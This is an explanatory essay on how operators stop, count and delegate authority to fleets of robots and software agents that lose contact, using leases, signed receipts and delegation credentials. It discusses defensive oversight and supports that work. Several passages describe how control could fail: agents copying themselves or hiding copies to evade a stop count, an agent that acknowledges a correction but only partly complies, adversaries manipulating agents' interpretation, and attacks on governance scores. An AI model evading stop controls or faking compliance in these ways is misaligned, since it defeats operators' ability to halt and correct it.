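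Ambrosin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations, giving all the devices the same secret key for simplicity. Stop receipts need a separate key for each robot, or someone who extracted the key from one robot could forge receipts for all 20. *ESAU* (2026), which checks swarms in a similar way, defines security as a negligible chance that the inspector accepts a swarm after an attacker has tampered with it. An operator should likewise give priority to avoiding a false all-clear, because it could send boats in among moving robots, while a missing receipt only causes delay.

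Confirming that every robot has stopped takes longer than stopping them. Suppose each robot passes the post as often as it meets any other robot. The order then takes about 34 minutes on average to reach all 20, and the receipt from the last robot takes about 18 more to get back if the robots keep driving after they receive the order. If they halt where they are, no robot is left moving to carry the last receipts, which can then reach the post only through an unbroken chain of radios. Without such a chain, the operator has to send a boat or a drone to collect the lists.

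### What 17 receipts out of 20 establish

If the operator has 17 valid receipts, they show that the holders of 17 known keys accepted the order and reported that they had stopped. The operator still can't be sure that all 17 are stopped now. One may have since obeyed an old order to resume, or a fault between a robot's computer and its motors may have left it moving after its software signed the receipt.

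The operator can't tell from the receipts whether the other three robots have stopped. A stop has to cover every robot, so 17 out of 20 isn't enough, though it would be a comfortable majority for computers voting on a database entry.

If the stopped robots keep driving, the operator should expect about three missing receipts after 50 minutes. Under the random-meeting model, the chance that even one is still missing after four hours is below one in a million, so the cause is then almost certainly something the model leaves out, such as a breakdown or an impassable river. The receipts carry names, so the operator knows which three robots to look for and can start in the streets they were last searching. Until someone finds them, the operator has to assume that all three are still working.

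### When the number of agents can change

An operator who deploys 20 robots knows how many have to stop, but can't be sure of the number when the agents are programs that can copy themselves or recruit others. *The “Worm” Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), by two researchers at Xerox, describes an early case in which programs looked for idle machines on a network and copied themselves onto them. A list of the programs made at launch would have been out of date as soon as one of them copied itself onto another machine.

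The count can fail if a single agent uses several names. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that this is practically impossible to prevent in a large network without a trusted authority to certify identities. If newcomers must solve a computing puzzle to join, a machine with ten times the power of the weakest permitted member can pass as ten members. If existing members can vouch for newcomers, a large enough group of dishonest members can add as many false names as it likes. An operator who accepted any 20 names as the full membership might receive all 20 receipts from one machine while agents on other machines kept running.

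A working agent may also be missing from the list. Suppose one of 20 agents copies itself, including its signing key. One copy stops and signs a valid receipt, so the operator counts 20 out of 20 receipts while the other copy keeps working. Locking the key into the original machine's hardware would keep the copy from signing anything, but the copy could still run.

The agents can't reliably maintain the list themselves either. Chandra and Toueg report that without timing assumptions, a group whose members may crash can't be guaranteed to agree on who its members are, even if it forces wrongly suspected members to crash. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a certifying authority has to ensure that each entity has exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person process. This process is easy for 20 robots on a truck, but slow for programs that may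 start new programs every minute.

The operator could require each receipt to name every agent that the sender has started or recruited, and wait for receipts from those agents as well. This would find the copies that honest agents had made, but a dishonest agent could leave its copies out. For a reliable count, something the agents can't alter, such as the machines they run on, has to control whether a new agent may start.

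### Partial stops and the order of stopping

During a shutdown, some robots will stop before others. Suppose the robots divide up streets by auction. If a stopped robot also stops transmitting, its neighbours may treat it as broken down and take over its street, which may be the one the operator wants cleared. A stopped robot should therefore keep broadcasting that it has stopped, and the others should not take over its street.

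A partial stop is more dangerous when robots share a load. Suppose four robots carry an 80-kilogram platform by its corners, with 20 kilograms on each. If one lets go, the two robots next to it must hold 40 kilograms each, the one diagonally opposite holds nothing, and the platform is about to tip. These robots do face the same problem as the generals, because one letting go alone is worse than none letting go. They are close together, so they can agree to let go at a set time a second or two ahead, but one may still miss the message.

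A procedure that doesn't depend on simultaneous action is safer. No robot lets go until the platform is on the ground, and each one slows down when it senses another resisting the motion. The robots can then detect a stop through the load, even if their radios fail.

Robots that relay messages need a different rule. One example is the chain of nine relays between the post and a tenth robot, which is searching a building a kilometre away. If the relay nearest the post shuts down before passing on the stop order, the other nine robots never receive it. If it passes on the order and then shuts down, the others stop but their receipts can't get back. Stopping the task and switching off the radio should therefore be separate steps. The choice of safe state also matters, since a drone that relays from the air may lose its line of sight when it lands.

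A stopped robot can never be sure that its radio is no longer needed. Aguilera and colleagues describe a protocol in which a sender repeats a message until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver has to stay ready to reply forever, because its last acknowledgement may have been lost. They cite a proof that when links lose messages, no protocol can both guarantee delivery and let every participant shut down permanently. But a robot has to switch off before its battery runs out, so its acknowledgement should state how long it expects to keep relaying messages.

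If the relays have to shut down or return to the post, the farthest should go first. The order to stop travels outward to the robot in the distant building, which stops and sends back its receipt. Each relay keeps working until it has passed on the receipts from every robot beyond it. Likewise, a robot holding a door open for another should let go only after the other robot is out.

If relays wait for receipts, one broken robot at the far end could keep all nine of them waiting. Each relay therefore needs a time limit, after which it leaves and reports which robots it left behind. If two robots depend on each other, for instance because one provides the light and the other the radio link, neither can safely leave first. Designers have to identify such pairs before the mission and program them to leave together.

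## What should an agent do when it hears nothing?

When three of 20 robots have not confirmed a stop command, the operator may not know whether they have stopped. If each robot was programmed before leaving the post to stop by itself after too long without contact, the operator can resolve that doubt by waiting until the time limit has passed.

### Machines that stop unless someone keeps them going

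An ordinary stop button works only if somebody presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt running systems, describes an accident in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

A dead-man's switch works the other way round. A train driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. A heavy bag can hold a pedal down, so many trains also require the driver to respond to a signal every so often.

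A watchdog timer does the same job inside a computer. Software has to reset a countdown regularly. If the software hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the computer restarts. On the spacecraft in *Learning in Orbit* (2026), the lowest-priority task has to reset the watchdog at least every ten seconds. That task runs only when more urgent tasks leave it time, so one stalled task is enough to trigger a restart. The computer then starts from a read-only copy of its basic software.

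Heartbeats extend the idea to a network. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), a drone whose heartbeats have stopped for a set time comes off the list of active members, and the others divide up its search area. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026), each drone broadcasts a claim to its place in a formation, so no list is needed. When a dead drone's claims fade, a neighbour takes its place if that place is more important than the neighbour's own. In tests that destroyed half the drones, the survivors restored 90% of the most important part of the formation in 96% of runs.

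Heartbeats between agents keep the mission going, which can work against the operator. If someone silently switched off half of a swarm that uses them, the other half would take over the missing agents' work. For oversight, the heartbeat has to come from the operator, and the agents have to stop when they no longer receive it.

If a computer at the post sends the heartbeat automatically, the signal shows only that the computer is running, and the post may be empty. A person should have to do something, such as answer a prompt, before the computer sends each heartbeat.

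### How a lease limits the stopping delay

A lease attaches an end time to the operator's heartbeat. Gray and Cheriton devised the method in *Leases* (1989) for computers that share files. A workstation keeps a copy of a file so that it doesn't have to fetch it from the server each time. The copy comes with a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval. If approval doesn't arrive because the workstation has crashed or the network has split, the server waits for the lease to expire. It can then accept the change without approval, because the workstation is not allowed to use its copy after the lease expires.

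Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of the Andrew file system, in which the server notified workstations when a file changed. If a notice didn't arrive, the workstation kept using the old copy, without any sign of a problem, until the next check, which ran every ten minutes. A fleet that relies only on stop commands has the same weakness, with no periodic check to limit how long it lasts.

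Suppose each robot in the flooded town may search only under a lease of length T, and the post keeps broadcasting signed renewals. When the operator decides to stop the search, the post sends no more. The newest renewal anywhere in the town was issued at that moment or earlier, so it expires at most T later. A robot whose clock is behind the post's by up to ε may stop that much later still. The stopping delay is therefore at most

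T + ε.

A lease stops every robot that obeys its timer, even one in a cellar or beyond an impassable river. In the town divided by a river, where a stop order needs about three hours on average to reach every robot, a two-hour lease stops them all within two hours plus the clock error. The operator should still send the order, because it reaches a typical robot much sooner.

Leases can also be used to stop a single robot. In Gray and Cheriton's design for files that many workstations share, the server periodically broadcasts an extension of all the leases. To free a file for changes, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for its lease to expire. An operator could likewise broadcast the names of the robots whose leases continue, and stop a robot by leaving it off the list.

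After a crash, Gray and Cheriton's server has to respect the leases it granted before the crash, and the simplest way is to wait until the longest one has expired. A replacement operator in the flooded town would have to wait in the same way. If nobody knows when the old post sent its last renewal, the wait starts when the new operator is sure that the old post has stopped sending renewals.

The guarantee fails if a robot ignores its timer. Gray and Cheriton exclude certain Byzantine failures, including faulty clocks. Designers can guard against ordinary software faults by putting the timer in a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, but an attacker with physical control of the robot could bypass that circuit too.

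### Why the lease runs from issue

A lease loses some of its useful life on the way to its holder. If the server grants a term T and delivery takes d, Gray and Cheriton calculate that the holder can safely use

max(0, T − d − ε).

They expected terms of seconds and message times of milliseconds, so the deduction hardly mattered. But when robots carry the messages, d can be an hour or more.

Counting the hour from when each robot receives a renewal, rather than from when the post issues it, would remove the limit on the stopping delay. Suppose the post issues its last renewal at two o'clock, and a robot carrying a copy is stuck in a cellar until half past four. It then meets a neighbour that never received that renewal and has already stopped. If the hour runs from receipt, the neighbour goes back to work until half past five, and another copy might turn up even later. If the hour runs from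 issue, every copy expires at three and the neighbour stays stopped.

Each renewal should therefore include its time of issue in the signed part, so that no carrier can alter it. A robot without an accurate clock could instead use the age recorded in the message, but the limit then depends on every carrier to measure time accurately and not falsify the age.

Clock errors are dangerous in only one direction for each party. A robot whose clock runs slow keeps working after its lease should have ended, and if the post's clock runs fast, the operator may send in the rescue boats too early. The opposite errors waste search time but put nobody at risk. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry with files, where the harmless errors only add traffic.

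Normal clock drift is tiny. A robot whose quartz clock loses 50 parts per million overruns a two-hour lease by about a third of a second. Larger errors can occur when a clock resets during a restart or when an attacker sends false satellite time signals. A robot that has lost track of the time should treat its lease as expired.

### How long a lease should last

With a short lease, robots will often stop when nobody wanted them to. Suppose the operator sets up a strong transmitter that robots can hear in the open but not inside buildings. Each robot picks up a fresh renewal at random, every m minutes on average. The chance that the next one takes longer than T to arrive is e^(−T/m). Since a new wait begins every m minutes on average, the mean time between false lapses is

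m × e^(T/m).

If m is 20 minutes, a robot stops falsely about once every 6.7 hours with a 60-minute lease and about once every 134 hours with a 120-minute lease.

| Lease | One robot stops falsely about once in | Some robot among the 20 stops falsely about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7 hours | 20 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 30 hours | 90 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 134 hours | 7 hours |
| 180 minutes | 2,700 hours | 135 hours |

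Each extra 20 minutes on the lease adds 20 minutes to the longest possible stopping delay and makes false lapses less frequent by a factor of 2.7. A false lapse lasts until the next renewal arrives, which takes 20 minutes on average. With the 60-minute lease, each robot is idle about 5% of the time, or one of the 20 robots at any given time on average, compared with about 0.25% of the time with the 120-minute lease.

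The actual delay before a robot stops is usually shorter than the limit. When the operator stops sending renewals, a robot's latest one is about 20 minutes old on average, so a robot with a 60-minute lease typically works for about another 40 minutes.

Renewals that arrive second-hand make false lapses more common. If each renewal is already 20 minutes old when the robot gets it, a 60-minute lease has only 40 minutes left, and a false lapse stops the robot about once every two and a half hours. Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease kept the server's traffic within 5% of what it would be if leases never expired. But their lease was thousands of times longer than the time a message took to arrive, while the lease in the flooded town may be only three times longer.

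### Outages that silence the whole group

These figures understate how often robots stop falsely, because they assume that gaps in contact are random and independent. Real outages often have a shared cause. Suppose the transmitter in the flooded town also loses power for three hours once every 24 hours. With a two-hour lease, each robot then stops falsely about once in 20 hours, instead of once in 134 hours. Extending the lease to three hours barely helps, because each outage still outlasts it. Each robot would stop falsely about once in 24 hours, instead of the once in 2,700 hours expected if gaps were random and independent.

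During a shared outage, all 20 robots also stop at nearly the same time, so the search halts. With independent gaps, one robot is idle while the other 19 search and carry messages.

The US Navy faced this problem in August 2025, when an outage of the Starlink satellite network affected millions of users worldwide. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*, the outage left two dozen uncrewed Navy boats bobbing off the California coast and halted a test for almost an hour. Reuters did not report whether the boats drifted because they were designed to do so when they lost their link. Under a one-hour lease renewed right up until the network failed, they would have had permission to carry on for the whole outage, with nobody able to intervene.

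A fleet can also overload its own link. During Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink had trouble maintaining a solid connection because controlling several boats and flying drones used so much data. Adding agents to a shared network can therefore raise the chance that they all lose contact at once.

Contact can also fail very fast. In July 2023, strong wind scattered a light show of 500 drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* that the control computer lost its connection to almost 400 of them within 20 seconds.

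### What different machines do when the link fails

An agent follows a lost-link procedure after a set time without contact. Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft treats its own receiver as the likely fault and may switch to a backup radio or restart its computer. This makes sense for a machine that nobody can reach to repair. A search robot could also try a second antenna before it stops trying to contact the operator.

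Automatic restarts meant to restore contact can also prevent it. *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat* (2023) describes a small satellite that rebooted after every 12 hours without commands and also reset its radio every 6 hours. Its orbit took almost exactly 90 minutes, which divides evenly into both periods. When the engineers couldn't contact the satellite, they considered whether it might be repeatedly switching off as it passed over the ground station. They took a mobile station to Alaska to listen from another place and get more passes in a day. Varying the interval between restarts would avoid this risk.

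A spacecraft that can't fix a problem enters safe mode, which is designed to preserve power and communication so that people on Earth can work out what went wrong. When Juno, a probe orbiting Jupiter, entered safe mode twice around a single close pass, it rebooted, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna toward Earth, according to NASA JPL. The spacecraft in *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) enters safe mode in steps, first turning toward the Sun in a slow roll and shutting down its scientific payload only if necessary.

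This caution takes time away from a spacecraft's work. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that safe-mode events take up 4% of normal spaceflight operating time, which is a lower bound on all time lost to anomalies. It estimates that better onboard diagnosis could reduce the impact of about half of these events, giving a space observatory roughly an extra week of work each year.

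Drones have less time to wait for help. The ones in Melbourne could hold their position in the air, return to the launch site, or land directly below. The pilot could also cut their motors. None of these options was reliably safe. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, but it couldn't because the wind was more than twice the drones' published limit. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so the ATSB judged that sending the whole swarm home was likely to cause multiple collisions. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the harbour.

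To make a mass return safer, *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* assigns each drone its own altitude in advance, so the drones don't need to negotiate altitudes after losing contact. A drone that can no longer navigate lands immediately.

Underwater vehicles are usually out of radio contact, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. If something goes wrong, many drop a weight and float to the surface, where they can use a satellite link. Floating up takes no engine power, but it may bring the vehicle up among ships, and it doesn't work under ice.

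Trains have had a lost-link procedure for much longer. Perez notes that the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893. In the usual air brake, pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If the pressure falls, a valve in each car applies the brake with air from the car's own tank. When a train breaks in two, the brake hose separates and both halves stop without anyone sending a command. The air in the tanks eventually leaks out, so a parked train also needs handbrakes, which hold without pressure.

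### What makes a stopped state safe

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the requirement is rarely specific enough to settle what counts as a safe state. Even a simple stop can do harm, as when someone presses an escalator's stop button for no reason and the sudden halt injures riders.

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories for industrial machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

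For a drone, cutting the motors in mid-air is a category 0 stop, landing and then switching off is category 1, and loitering resembles category 2. The Melbourne drones used a category 0 stop as a last resort. If a drone left the permitted area and didn't come back, its motors shut down and it fell.

In the flooded town, a category 0 stop could leave a robot rolling down a wet ramp or drifting in the current. A category 1 stop would let it drive to firm ground first. A category 2 stop would let it brace against the water until its battery ran down. The categories concern power to the moving parts, so the radio can stay on in all three.

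Standing still is also risky if other agents keep moving. Jeans reported for Reuters that a drone boat stalled during a US naval test off California in the summer of 2025. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. A stopped agent should therefore broadcast its position if possible, and other agents need sensors to avoid it when it can't broadcast.

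Where an agent stops can matter as much as how it stops. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, observe that an aircraft can't pull over to the side of the road. If it has to choose where to land, it must weigh the risk to people, vehicles and buildings below, possibly with incomplete information and a fault of its own. Software would then be deciding which people to put at risk.

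Designers of light shows avoid this by making the drones come straight down and keeping people out from under them. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about a thousand drones fell during a show at Sydney's Vivid festival. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, 83 landed in the harbour and six on the boardwalk, and nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, said that "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off had made the drones' positions unreliable and triggered their automatic failsafe. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to complete it in the last quarter of the year.

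According to Skymagic, the drones could no longer determine their positions reliably, which is different from losing contact with an operator. The outcome still shows how much a safe state depends on its surroundings. The descent was harmless over water with spectators kept back, but it could have killed someone over a crowd. In Orlando in December 2024, drones from a show fell into spectators, and a seven-year-old boy needed emergency surgery. DroneXL says the Sydney failsafe worked but argues that interference from a harbour full of phones, Wi-Fi and marine radios is foreseeable.

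### Does stopping on silence give a jammer an off switch?

If robots stop when they lose contact, anyone who can block their signals can stop them. Jamming requires neither a signing key nor an understanding of the orders. The jammer has to block every renewal until the leases run out, but that may not take long if the leases are short. An enemy could then collect the stopped robots. In a rescue, even accidental interference could halt the search while people were trapped.

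The objection is serious, but the opposite rule also gives the jammer power. If robots carry on after losing contact, a jammer can block the operator's stop order. Designers have to decide whether they would rather let an attacker stop the robots or let an attacker keep the operator from stopping them. Carrying on may be acceptable for a robot that only takes photographs, but it is much harder to justify for one that can break down doors. For weapons, the choice also depends on law and military policy.

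Some designs let agents keep working after they lose contact. In *LAEI* (2026), drones that stop receiving guidance from a supervising "mothership" continue with their last valid assignment. This prevents an adversary from stopping the drones by jamming their communications, but unless designers add a time limit, there is also no limit on how long the drones could take to stop after an operator tries to stop them.

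An agent can also go looking for contact. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) presents a method for returning a separated drone to the operating area and reconnecting it with its swarm. The method worked in simulation without taking the drone into unsafe areas, but the computing it needs grows exponentially with the size of the model, and the researchers left hardware tests for future work. Moving helps against a jammer that covers a fixed area, but less so if the attacker can guess where the drones will go.

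A graduated response gives each power its own lease, with the most dangerous ending first. In the flooded town it might look like this:

| Age of the newest renewal | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 minutes | Searches, and may force doors |
| 60 to 120 minutes | Searches, but forces no doors |
| 120 to 150 minutes | Stops searching and drives toward the post, passing on messages |
| Over 150 minutes | Parks on firm, high ground with its radio on |

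If renewals arrive at random every 20 minutes on average, a robot loses permission to force doors about once every 7 hours and stops searching about once every 134 hours. A jammer has to transmit for up to two hours to end the search, and people can use that time to locate its signal. The operator still knows that, apart from clock error, no robot will force a door more than an hour after the last renewal or search more than two hours after it.

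A robot that detects jamming should look for another route to the operator without extending its lease. Strong radio noise suggests an attack rather than a thick wall, but if robots extended their leases in response, an attacker could keep them working by jamming them.

Jamming is harder when renewals can travel by more than one route. A second radio link helps if it doesn't depend on the same satellites, frequencies or power supply as the first. A robot can also collect a fresh renewal by cable at the post, drive out of the jammed area and pass it on to other robots, provided the trip takes less time than the lease lasts.

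Designers also need to keep a stopped robot from becoming easier to hijack. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (2026) describes satellites that switch from encrypted operation to a safe mode, which puts robustness ahead of security, if no valid command arrives within a set time. To avoid a long wait, engineers can add an unencrypted command that triggers the switch at once, but an attacker who learns the command can use it too. An attacker could presumably also force the switch by jamming the satellite until its timer runs out. A robot in its safe state should therefore still reject any order without a valid signature.

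Jamming also does less damage if the robots recover by themselves. A robot that stopped only because its lease ran out can go back to work when a renewal arrives. One that stopped on an operator's order has to wait for a resume command that refers to that order, so that a routine renewal can't undo a deliberate stop.

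## How can authority be delegated, checked and withdrawn offline?

A lease sets how long a robot may keep working without hearing from its operator. The operator must also decide what the robot may do in that time, and the robot needs a way to tell a genuine order from a forged one when it can't contact the operator to check.

### What an operator hands over

Suppose the operator sends robot 14 into the flooded town to find survivors. The operator can limit it to the streets north of the river, tell it to finish by four o'clock, and have it turn back when its battery falls to 30%. Acts that nobody can undo, such as forcing a door, need a separate limit, because the operator can't reverse them at the next contact the way they can redirect a robot that has searched the wrong street.

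The robot has to be able to check each limit with its own sensors, clock and memory. It can follow "no more than three doors" offline, but it can follow "only doors whose owners have agreed" only if it sets out with a list of addresses.

Armed forces handle the same problem with mission-type orders, which give a subordinate the goal and the limits but leave the method open. Enloe wants drone swarms to work this way. A drone that navigates by itself can accept such an order, unlike one in a centrally controlled light show. Enloe's examples of limits include a cap on fuel and an instruction to go around another country's airspace. Commanders could set these limits before or during the mission.

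The comparison with soldiers is imperfect because a simple robot has only the wording of its orders. A lieutenant told to hold a bridge until a convoy crosses will probably work out what to do if the convoy turns back. An agent built on a language model can interpret the purpose behind an order, but this creates another weakness. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposed governance framework for military AI agents, describes "interpretive divergence", in which an enemy plants false intelligence or fakes sensor readings so that the agent misreads a genuine order. A fixed limit, such as three doors, still applies even if the robot has misunderstood why it is searching.

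### A budget for acts that nobody can undo

Sahoo's framework turns the limit on irreversible acts into a number. Every action a has a score ι(a), from 0 for something fully reversible, such as reading a database, to 1 for something like transmitting permission to release a weapon. The agent adds up the scores of its actions so far:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ).

When the running total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. This catches a series of small steps that each look harmless but together commit the operator to something nobody approved.

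Suppose forcing a lock scores 0.3 and robot 14 has a budget of 1.0. After three locks its total is 0.9, still under budget, so it may force a fourth and finish at 1.2. To avoid overshooting, the robot should add the next act's score to its total before deciding whether to go ahead. Sahoo requires agents to show the operator their planned actions and the projected total, but the operator can see these only when there is a link.

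The right score also depends on circumstances. Forcing the door of an empty house does little harm, but forcing a door that is holding back floodwater could drown the people behind it. Sahoo lists factors to consider, such as how many people or things an act affects, and leaves the agent's developers to assign the scores under standards set by regulators.

The framework adds a second budget for the whole group. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have a budget of 5.0 each, and the group has a budget of 25.0. If every drone used its full budget, the total would be 40, so the group limit is meant to take effect first. However, a drone can only know the group's total if the others report what they have used. If the group split into two halves that can't communicate, each half could use 20 without detecting that the combined total of 40 exceeds the limit.

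The commander could instead divide the 25 in advance, giving each drone 3.125. The limit would then hold however the network splits, but some drones would run out while others had allowance to spare. Drones that meet could transfer unused allowance, provided the giver deducts it before sending. A lost message would waste the allowance being sent but wouldn't raise the total. Transfers still rely on honest drones, because a dishonest one could give the same allowance to two others that never meet.

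### A single score for control

Sahoo also proposes a "control quality score" that tracks how much control people have over the agents at any moment. The score is the lowest of six measures, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part.

| Measure | What it tracks | Can an agent update it while out of contact? |
|---|---|---|
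| Interpretive alignment | How closely the agent's reading of instructions matches what the operator meant | No |
| Correction impact | How much the agent changes its behaviour after a correction, compared with what the operator intended | No |
| Epistemic alignment | The gap between the agent's confidence in key judgements and the operator's | No |
| Irreversibility remaining | The share of the budget still unspent | Yes |
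| Synchronisation freshness | Time since the operator last confirmed the agent's summary of its state and plans | Yes |
| Swarm coherence | The share of agents that respond to test commands and follow their last confirmed orders | No |

An agent that loses contact can therefore only keep two of the six up to date. Freshness falls steadily with time:

1 − (time since the last confirmed summary) / (longest time allowed).

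The score sets one of five response levels. The last column below shows when a robot would reach each level through silence alone if the longest time allowed were 150 minutes.

| Score | Level | What changes | Time since last confirmed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Nothing | Under 30 minutes |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More frequent check-ins and test commands | 30 to 60 minutes |
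| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only, with the budget frozen | 60 to 90 minutes |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Self-preservation only, with permission needed for each action | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Preset behaviour such as returning to base or powering down | Over 120 minutes |

For an agent out of contact, the score thus works much like a set of leases that expire one after another. Sahoo puts the restrictions outside the agent's planning software. When the score falls below 0.4, a separate layer removes tools from the agent, so the agent can't reason its way around the rule.

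Under a further rule, an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until it synchronises again. This rule is too strict for the flooded town. Check-ins in Sahoo's example are 15 minutes apart, and a robot that passes the post at random, once every 100 minutes on average, would miss about six out of seven of them.

The formulas also appear to conflict. Once a drone with a budget of 5.0 has used more than 2.0, less than 60% is left. Its control score then falls below 0.6, which freezes the budget, so the drone can't use most of the remaining 3.0. The dashboard's low-budget alert appears only when 30% is left, after the freeze has begun.

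Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which the eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an adversary feeds them false sensor data suggesting a valuable target, and three drones accept it. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones, and recovers to 0.86 after the commander resets that drone's beliefs. The example shows how the parts are supposed to fit together, but its figures are not experimental results. Nobody has tested the thresholds, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating.

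The score is the lowest of its component measures, so it can't capture the combined effect of the drone's false beliefs and its poor response to correction, although Sahoo argues that it did. At the worst moment, the measure for beliefs was 0.58 and the measure for correction was 0.67, so the score would have been 0.58 even if the measure for correction had been perfect.

The score also makes a new kind of attack possible, which Sahoo calls "denial of governance". For example, an attacker could fake strange behaviour by some drones so that the group isolates members that are working properly. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them randomly within approved ranges. That may help against an attacker trying to push a measure just past its threshold, but a jammer can exceed the threshold for silence without knowing it, by continuing to transmit.

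### Checking an order without calling the post

Limits and budgets are only useful if the robot can check that they came from someone entitled to set them, and digital signatures let it do this offline. The operator holds a private key, which is a secret number, and every robot leaves the post with the matching public key in its memory. The operator's computer uses the private key to sign each order. Any robot can use the public key to check the signature, but can't use it to sign orders. If someone changes a single character of a signed order, the check fails.

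A valid signature shows who issued an order and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the order is still in force, so orders also need sequence numbers and expiry times.

The operator may want other people to direct the robots too. A team leader in a rescue boat, for instance, may be next to several robots while all of them are out of contact with the post. The leader needs a credential from the operator and a way to pass part of that authority to a robot.

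Software agents often do this online. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposal for groups of AI agents, notes that the standard way to exchange an access token for a narrower one requires a network request each time one agent delegates to another. In the flooded town, each request could take hours.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a permission that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer starts with a secret root key K and an identifier for the permission, and computes

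s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

To add a restriction such as "north of the river only", the holder computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction)

and passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The next holder can add another restriction in the same way, using s₁ as the key. They can't remove the first restriction, because that would require s₀, and nobody can work backwards from s₁ to find it. Someone who knows K can recompute the whole chain and see whether the final code matches.

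Checking a macaroon requires its root key. This suits a cloud service that checks permissions it issued. In the flooded town, every robot would need a copy of the root key K, so, as with a shared key for stop receipts, anyone who captured one robot could forge permissions for all 20. Giving each robot a different root key would confine the damage to the captured robot, but the robots could no longer check one another's permissions.

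Public-key signatures avoid this trade-off. Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, describe credentials in which each party signs a statement naming the public key of the next. They write each statement as a list of five items: issuer I, subject S, whether the subject may delegate further D, what it authorises A, and the period when it is valid V. Two statements combine as follows:

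(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂).

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. The rule applies only if S₁ is the same key as I₂ and D₁ permits delegation. An overlap can't be larger than either set, so a permission can shrink but never grow as it passes along the chain.

### One chain, from operator to robot

Suppose that at noon the operator gives a team leader authority over the streets north of the river. At half past twelve, while out of contact with the post, the leader gives part of that authority to robot 14.

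| | Operator to team leader | Team leader to robot 14 | What robot 14 may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | North of the river | Mill Street | Search Mill Street |
| Doors | Up to 10 | Up to 3 | Force up to 3 |
| Valid | 12:00 to 16:00 | 12:30 to 14:00 | Work from 12:30 to 14:00 |
| May delegate | Yes | No | Pass nothing on |

Robot 14 receives both statements from the leader's radio. It uses the operator's public key, which it has carried since leaving the post, to check the signature on the first statement. That statement contains the leader's public key, which the robot uses to check the second. It then confirms that the second statement names Robot 14's key, works out where the two statements overlap, and compares the times with its clock. It doesn't need to have met the leader before.

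If the leader had written six o'clock by mistake, the SPKI rule would still end the permission at four, when the leader's own authority ends. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a protocol for AI software agents, is stricter and rejects any credential that grants more authority than the one it came from. This makes tampering obvious, but a mistake by the leader could leave the robot with no valid permission until the two next meet.

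In Prakash's measurements, each extra delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the message, and a laptop checked a chain of five in under a millisecond. A chain like robot 14's would take up less than a kilobyte, which the town's slow radio link can carry in under a second. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts at six kinds of attack, including forged tokens and widened permissions. Prakash designed both the attacks and the protocol, so the tests show that the software works as intended but don't show that a determined attacker would fail. The protocol doesn't try to stop a holder from misusing a permission within its limits.

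Narrowing each credential doesn't limit how many the leader can issue. A leader who may force ten doors could give each of five robots permission to force ten. Each credential would pass the check because none exceeds ten, yet together the robots could force 50 doors. Prakash's budgets cap individual tokens, and the surrounding software has to track the total. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another system for AI agents, tracks the remaining budget at a gateway that approves each action, but robots in a partition have no shared gateway. The operator can guarantee the total only by allocating doors to named robots in advance, which leaves the leader less free to respond to what the team finds.

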